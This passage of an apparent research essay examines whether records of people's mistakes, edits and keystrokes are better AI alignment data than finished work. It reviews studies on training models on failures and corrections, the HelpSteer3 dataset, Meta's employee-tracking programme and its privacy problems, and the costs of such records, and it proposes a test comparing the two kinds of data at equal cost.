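| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The last column gives the share of tasks that the model completed at least once in three tries. The amount of text was the same, so the results are good evidence that recoveries taught the model something that successful runs didn't.

Full recovery was still rare. Starting right after one of its own mistakes, the original model completed 1.2% of tasks and the trained one 4.7%. Neither completed any when starting 20 or more steps later. Noticing the error didn't help much. Six agents together succeeded in 15.6% of runs where they noticed the error, compared with 12.2% of runs where they didn't.

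### When failed steps do harm

Leaving a mistake in the text can also make a model's later work worse. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had led two models to wrong answers and identified lines of thought that the models had abandoned. They cut the reasoning off after an abandoned line of thought and had the model continue with that part left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer in each case.

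| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarised | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

The models did worse when these abandoned branches remained in their context. The effect may be smaller in general, because the experiment used only reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, and removing almost any part of that reasoning might have helped.

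*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in long, repetitive tasks. Models made more errors when they could see their own earlier ones, and did better when they could see only the most recent turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Feng and colleagues' result, since the mistakes there were in the reasoning.

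Backtracking doesn't always mean that a model has fixed its mistake, either. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests models on finding the best explanation for some evidence, backtracking midway through the reasoning was more common before wrong answers than before right ones. The backtracking may be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of failure.

Models can also learn to abandon ideas by training on reasoning in which this happens often. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained models on reasoning from either DeepSeek R1 or GPT-oss-120B about the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. All the reasoning led to correct answers, but R1 more often jumped to a new idea without following up the last one, and models trained on its reasoning did the same. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five tests after training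 on R1's reasoning, compared with 62.7% after training on GPT-oss's.

The two teachers differ in other ways, so a more informative test used only R1's reasoning. Dropping the 20% of examples with the highest proportion of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively" raised the average to 59.4%. Dropping the longest 20% instead lowered it to 54.5%. Length was therefore not the problem, and some long struggles with a problem were worth keeping.

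Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still be useful for training. Tian and colleagues trained models on mathematical reasoning with either right or wrong final answers. The two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both scored about 53.5% on mathematics. On general reasoning, the version trained on wrong answers scored 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the version trained on right ones.

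It's unclear how much of this came from mistakes in reasoning. When Tian and colleagues classified the wrong mathematics answers, 71% fell under "Evaluation System", a label that suggests a problem with the marking. In a second collection, on general knowledge, only 23% fell under that label, and the benefit on other subjects was much smaller.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) suggests that a model's size matters too. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, slightly more than the 15.4% it scored after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. An 8-billion-parameter model scored only 3.5% with the failed runs and 5.6% with the successful ones. But the larger model scored 20.6% after training on 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, so the comparison with Claude's runs doesn't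 show that failures are better training data than successes.

Mistakes seem most useful when a successful correction follows them and the model trains on that correction. They do more harm when the model learns to explore aimlessly, or has to keep working with a long failed attempt in its context.

### Better recovery is not knowledge of a goal

In all of these studies, the researchers had already decided what counted as success. The shirt had to go on the hanger, the mathematics problems had correct answers, and each computer task had a required outcome. The models became better at these tasks, but their scores don't show that they learned anyone's goals from corrections.

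Training on mistakes can work even when there is little intention behind them, as one of Ye and colleagues' experiments shows. They took correct solutions and made fake mistakes by inserting a random step from later in the solution, followed by the right step as its correction. Nobody had made these mistakes, and some weren't wrong, because certain steps could come in either order. The models still learned almost as much as they did from carefully designed errors.

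*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) goes further and changes the goal of failed runs so that they can be reused, on the idea that a run that fails at one task is often a correct demonstration of another. If someone asks for a table on Friday and the agent books Saturday, the run becomes an example of booking a table for Saturday. Human raters judged about 97% of the new labels correct on one set of web tasks. This is a sensible way to teach booking, but the new example no longer records that the person wanted Friday.

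The robot recoveries could mislead an observer in a different way. When the person moves the hanger away from the shirt, they are following the researchers' instruction to return to a familiar position. An observer who didn't know about the instruction might conclude that the person wanted the hanger kept away from the shirt.

The salad order is closer to an example of learning what someone wants, because the request didn't say what the usual order was. An agent that goes back to check the order history has learned to look for the user's preference. But it finds that preference in the history, and its mistake only shows that it hasn't looked yet.

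To test whether corrections teach a goal, researchers would need a new situation in which the possible goals call for different actions. They could train one model on finished emails and another on the typing records, both from writers who wanted to be tactful. Then they could ask each model to reschedule a meeting with a colleague who has just been ill. A model that learned to be tactful might add a kind sentence, while one that only learned to cut words would leave it out.

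## Recording the process: what to keep, what it costs and how it distorts

Alignment data, which developers use to train AI systems to do what people want, usually includes the result of someone's work or judgement but not the steps that led to it. A developer who wanted to train one model on finished emails and another on records of how emails were typed would have trouble finding the typing records.

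### What alignment datasets store

OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) contains example replies that volunteers wrote and other volunteers' rankings of them. HelpSteer2 (2024), from the chipmaker Nvidia, contains scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The AI company Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness consists of preference pairs. A preference pair doesn't show whether someone chose a reply without hesitating or first picked the other one, reread both and switched.

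Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), keeps more. Three to five people each wrote a few sentences about what was good or bad in a model's response. A separate group then edited some of the responses to address these comments and summarized their changes. The dataset has comments on 81,642 responses and edited versions of 14,461.

The comments and the edits came from different people, though. Early on, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues count these as bad edits, which makes sense because they wanted to train a model to follow feedback. But anyone studying the editors' own preferences would learn more from these edits than from the ones that followed the comments.

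Even then, an observer could wrongly conclude that the editors preferred short answers. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues think the editors were partly saving themselves work, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

The dataset also doesn't record which comments each editor acted on. Wang and colleagues used a language model to guess this by checking whether the editor's summary dealt with the problem each comment raised. Editors could have recorded it in a few seconds with a tick box beside each comment, but only while they were still editing.

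Cleaning the data can also remove evidence. Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose writers agreed most about how helpful a response was, because they found that a writer who disagreed with the others tended to be mistaken. But that writer may sometimes want something different.

### From a first draft to a screen recording

Text takes up little space. An average HelpSteer3 edit, with its draft and comments, is about 4,500 characters, two and a half times the length of the edited response alone. All 14,461 edits would fit easily on a phone. The main expense is people, because each edited response needed at least three to comment on it and another to edit it.

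More detailed records need more storage and cleaning. The table gives rough sizes for a 150-word email that takes ten minutes and 1,500 key presses, with screen video recorded at 1 megabit per second.

| Record | Size | What it could reveal about the goal | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 1 KB | Only what the text itself suggests | Checking the text |
| First full draft and final version | 2 KB | Whether the writer rejected anything in the draft | Deciding what counts as the first draft |
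| Saved versions with reasons | 6 KB | Whether a phrase went because it was rude or because the email was too long | Writing the reasons and checking them against the changes |
| Keystrokes with times | 45 KB | Whether the writer deleted a phrase at once or trimmed it later | Removing passwords and private text, and separating typing errors from changes of meaning |
| Screen recording | 75 MB | What the writer was looking at during a pause | Finding and hiding other people's information |

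A saved first draft can mislead an observer about the writer's goals. If a writer types "which you have already moved twice" and deletes it immediately, the first draft won't contain those words. The reproach appears there only if the writer left it in until later. If every writer types the reproach at some point, finding it in the first draft is evidence against tact, just as the lack of an immediate deletion was in the earlier example. An observer who compared the first draft with the final version and took the reproach's removal as a sign of tact would be wrong more often than right.

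A short, true reason, such as "sounds like blame", would correct this mistake. Keystrokes would also help by showing when the deletion happened. But a keystroke log can be hard to follow without the screen, since the same words might be going into an email, a search box or a private note. A screen recording would show where the words were going, but it would be about 75,000 times the size of the finished email and still wouldn't explain every pause.

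Saving versions with reasons for the changes is probably the best tradeoff for most writing tasks. These records are small, people can check them before handing them over, and they address why something changed. Recording keystrokes is worth the extra data cleaning mainly when the timing of a change matters.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its US employees use their computers, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters that new software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots for context.

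According to an internal memo, Meta's models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help just by doing their daily work. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. The stated aim was therefore to teach models computer skills rather than people's values, and a model can learn to use a dropdown menu without learning why people choose a particular option.

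A Meta employee's analysis found that the software could also access code changes, the web addresses people visited and anything they copied and pasted, according to a Reuters report on Allwork.Space. The employee wrote in a post that Meta could use this data to build an AI that could determine which document to paste something into and what to do next. Meta disputed the post's conclusions. Even an AI that could do this might have learned only what people usually do next, not what they were trying to achieve.

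Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports that OpenAI collected finished work instead, by asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. Removing confidential material from one spreadsheet takes much less work than removing it from weeks of keystrokes.

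Meta's employees objected almost immediately. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that staff asked how the company would avoid capturing users' personal details, or their own health and financial information, when the tool could run on Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested not checking personal email on a work computer, and said nobody could opt out on a work laptop. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people. Some employees feared the data would help build systems that could replace them, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme.

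There were also practical complaints. DIGIT reports that the software drained batteries and sharply increased some home workers' internet use. On 2 June, Meta made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to a memo described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026).

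Less than three weeks later, on 18 June, Meta discovered that its own staff could access the data, but its first fix didn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the material that anyone at the company could reportedly have read. A Meta spokesperson said the company had no sign that employees had accessed any of it improperly, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Bosworth had told staff in April that the programme had completed a privacy review.

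In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it used the data to train a model, so the case provides no evidence that such records improve a model's computer skills, let alone its understanding of what people want.

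### How recording changes the work

People may work differently when they know someone is watching. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could see every production line. Workers had found faster ways to do their jobs, but hid them when anyone was watching, partly because hiding them was easier than explaining them. When Bernstein arranged for curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%. A camera on the open floor would have recorded the official method, and an observer might have thought the workers preferred it.

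An employer's measurements can also distort the record. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments and asked why she took so long with each patient, though many had chronic conditions and she often needed interpreters. If she had started cutting appointments short, her records would make it look as if she valued speed. This is one person's account, and Meta promised not to use its data this way, but workers who don't believe such a promise may behave as if there were no promise.

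If recording changes how people write, the trace can become much less useful. Someone who deletes a reproach to avoid offending a colleague probably doesn't want an employer to see it either. Suppose that, once recording starts, tactful writers type and delete a reproach 30% of the time instead of 60%, while the rate for people who want to be brief stays at 10%. The record's information about the goal then falls from 0.21 bits to 0.05. An observer who doesn't know about the change will also be too confident, and on seeing the deletion will put the chance that the writer wanted to be tactful at 86% when it is now 75%.

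Asking people to talk while they work can change how quickly and how well they work. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who did it silently. Only saying their thoughts aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, but those who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

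If people explain every step, they may avoid some of the mistakes that the researchers hoped to record. Thinking aloud without explaining each step is less likely to have this effect, but it makes pauses harder to interpret because people spend some of the time talking. Asking people for their reasons afterwards, while replaying the record, doesn't affect the original task. It may affect the next one, because people who expect to explain their changes may make only those that are easy to explain.

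Payment can also encourage people to stage mistakes. If a company pays more for records with many corrections, a writer can earn more by repeatedly typing "Thrusday" and fixing it. Paying the same for every completed task would remove this incentive, although some people might still perform a little because they know they are being recorded.

A pause button creates a different problem, because people are most likely to use it when they're doing something sensitive. The record would have plenty of routine scheduling but very few difficult conversations, where tact matters most. *After protests*, from heise online, reports that some Meta staff repeatedly ignored the request for consent and others found ways to turn the software off. Researchers should mark such gaps as missing data, because treating them as periods without corrections would bias the results.

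### Consent and other people in the record

The employee who deletes a reproach from an email may have agreed to the recording, but the colleague it describes has not. The deleted words may be more sensitive than the email, since the writer decided that the colleague shouldn't see them. If they leak, they cause the offence that the deletion was meant to prevent.

Many work tools are full of other people's information. RTÉ notes that Meta's software covered hundreds of websites, including the messaging service Slack, so an employee's screen could easily show messages from people who didn't know about the recording. In one example from the Associated Press story, college administrators read an instructor's comments on students' personal essays. The story also cites an investigation by three universities, which found that some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses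 and other data with hundreds of outside companies without making this clear.

An employee's consent is also weak if they can't refuse. When Meta launched the programme, US employees couldn't opt out of it on their work laptops. Platformer reports that Meta couldn't use the software in Europe because of privacy laws and worker protections.

Limiting who can see the raw data helps only while the limits work. Meta said that strict controls gave only a few engineers access, according to heise online, but the flaw in June left the data open to everyone at the company. Removing private content is safer, but it can remove the evidence too. If a company kept the clicks but replaced people's exact words with a summary such as "edited an email, then sent it", the summary would protect the colleague but leave out the reproach. That loss matters little for teaching a model to use menus, since the clicks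 are still there, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the writer wanted.

One compromise is to keep the record on the writer's own computer and let them remove anything they like before sharing it. Writers would probably remove some of their more embarrassing mistakes, which would make the record look more like a polished demonstration. If each removal left a visible mark, the observer could at least see where something was missing.

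Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using invented colleagues and situations. This keeps other people's private lives out of the record, although the writers may care less about offending someone who doesn't exist.

### A test at equal cost

Researchers could use such tasks to find out whether process traces are worth the money. The test should use the same people and the same tasks for both kinds of data, and give each kind the same budget. It could work like this:

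1. Fifty people each write down, in private, what matters most to them in messages to colleagues. The researchers don't look at these statements until the end.
2. Each person writes 24 short emails to invented colleagues. The researchers record the process for ten of them, chosen at random, and tell the writer which ones.
3. One group of observers sees all 24 finished emails from each person. Another sees only the ten full traces, which cost the same in total. The observers can be people or programs.
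4. A week later, each writer chooses between pairs of finished messages in new situations where likely goals conflict. For example, a colleague has asked for a favour that the writer must refuse, and one reply is kind but long while the other is short and blunt.
5. The observers predict these choices, and the researchers compare their accuracy.

Someone else should write the messages in step 4, so the observers can't succeed just by recognising a person's usual phrases. Comparing the recorded emails with the unrecorded ones would also show whether recording changed the finished work.

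As an illustration, suppose that writers earn $24 an hour and take ten minutes to write an email, which costs $4. Checking the finished email costs another $1, for a total of $5. A full trace adds $2 for the writer to spend five minutes explaining the changes afterwards and $5 for someone to clean and check the log, which brings the total to $12. With $6,000 for each kind of data, or $120 per writer, the researchers can buy 24 finished emails or ten traces from each writer.

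To see which is the better buy, suppose each writer is equally likely to want tact or brevity. A kind phrase appears in 60% of finished emails by writers who want tact and 40% of those by writers who want brevity. Traces include the finished emails, so they also contain this clue. In some tasks, the writer is also tempted to complain, for example because a colleague has moved a meeting twice. In those tasks, the trace shows on-the-spot deletions at the original rates of 60% for tact and 10% for brevity. To keep the sums simple, the example ignores the writers' explanations and treats the clues as independent.

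Each clue multiplies the odds of one goal against the other, so the clues' contributions to the log odds add up. On average, a finished email adds 0.081 to the log odds of the writer's true goal, and the deletion record from a tempting task adds 0.65. The 24 finished emails together add about 1.95, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1.

| What $120 buys | Tempting tasks among the traces | Typical odds in favour of the true goal |
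|---|---|---|
| 24 finished emails | – | 7 to 1 |
| 10 traces | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 traces | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 traces | 5 | 58 to 1 |

With these numbers, the traces are worth the money if at least two of the ten tasks tempt people to write something they'll reject. If most of the emails are routine, buying more finished emails is better.

The advantage disappears if recording makes people more careful. Suppose tactful writers write and then delete the reproach only 30% of the time, as in the earlier example. Even with five tempting tasks, the traces then give odds of only about 4 to 1, and the finished emails give stronger evidence for the same money. Secure recording software could also reduce the advantage. If it takes $1,500 of the budget, the rest buys about seven traces per person instead of ten. At least three of those must then come from tempting tasks for traces to remain the better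 value, even if recording doesn't change how people write.

A real test would need to measure these probabilities rather than assume them. The observers would also need some practice on other writers whose goals they know, and that practice should count against the same budget.

The private statements provide a second check, because a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the goal, as the simulated grids showed earlier. If observers who saw traces predicted more choices but described the writers' goals less accurately, they might have learned the writers' habits rather than their goals. The statements may also be wrong, because people don't always know what they'll care about until they have to choose.

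The writers should also make some of the choices in step 4 twice, a few days apart. If they change their minds on a fifth of those choices, even an observer who understood their goals perfectly couldn't predict every choice.
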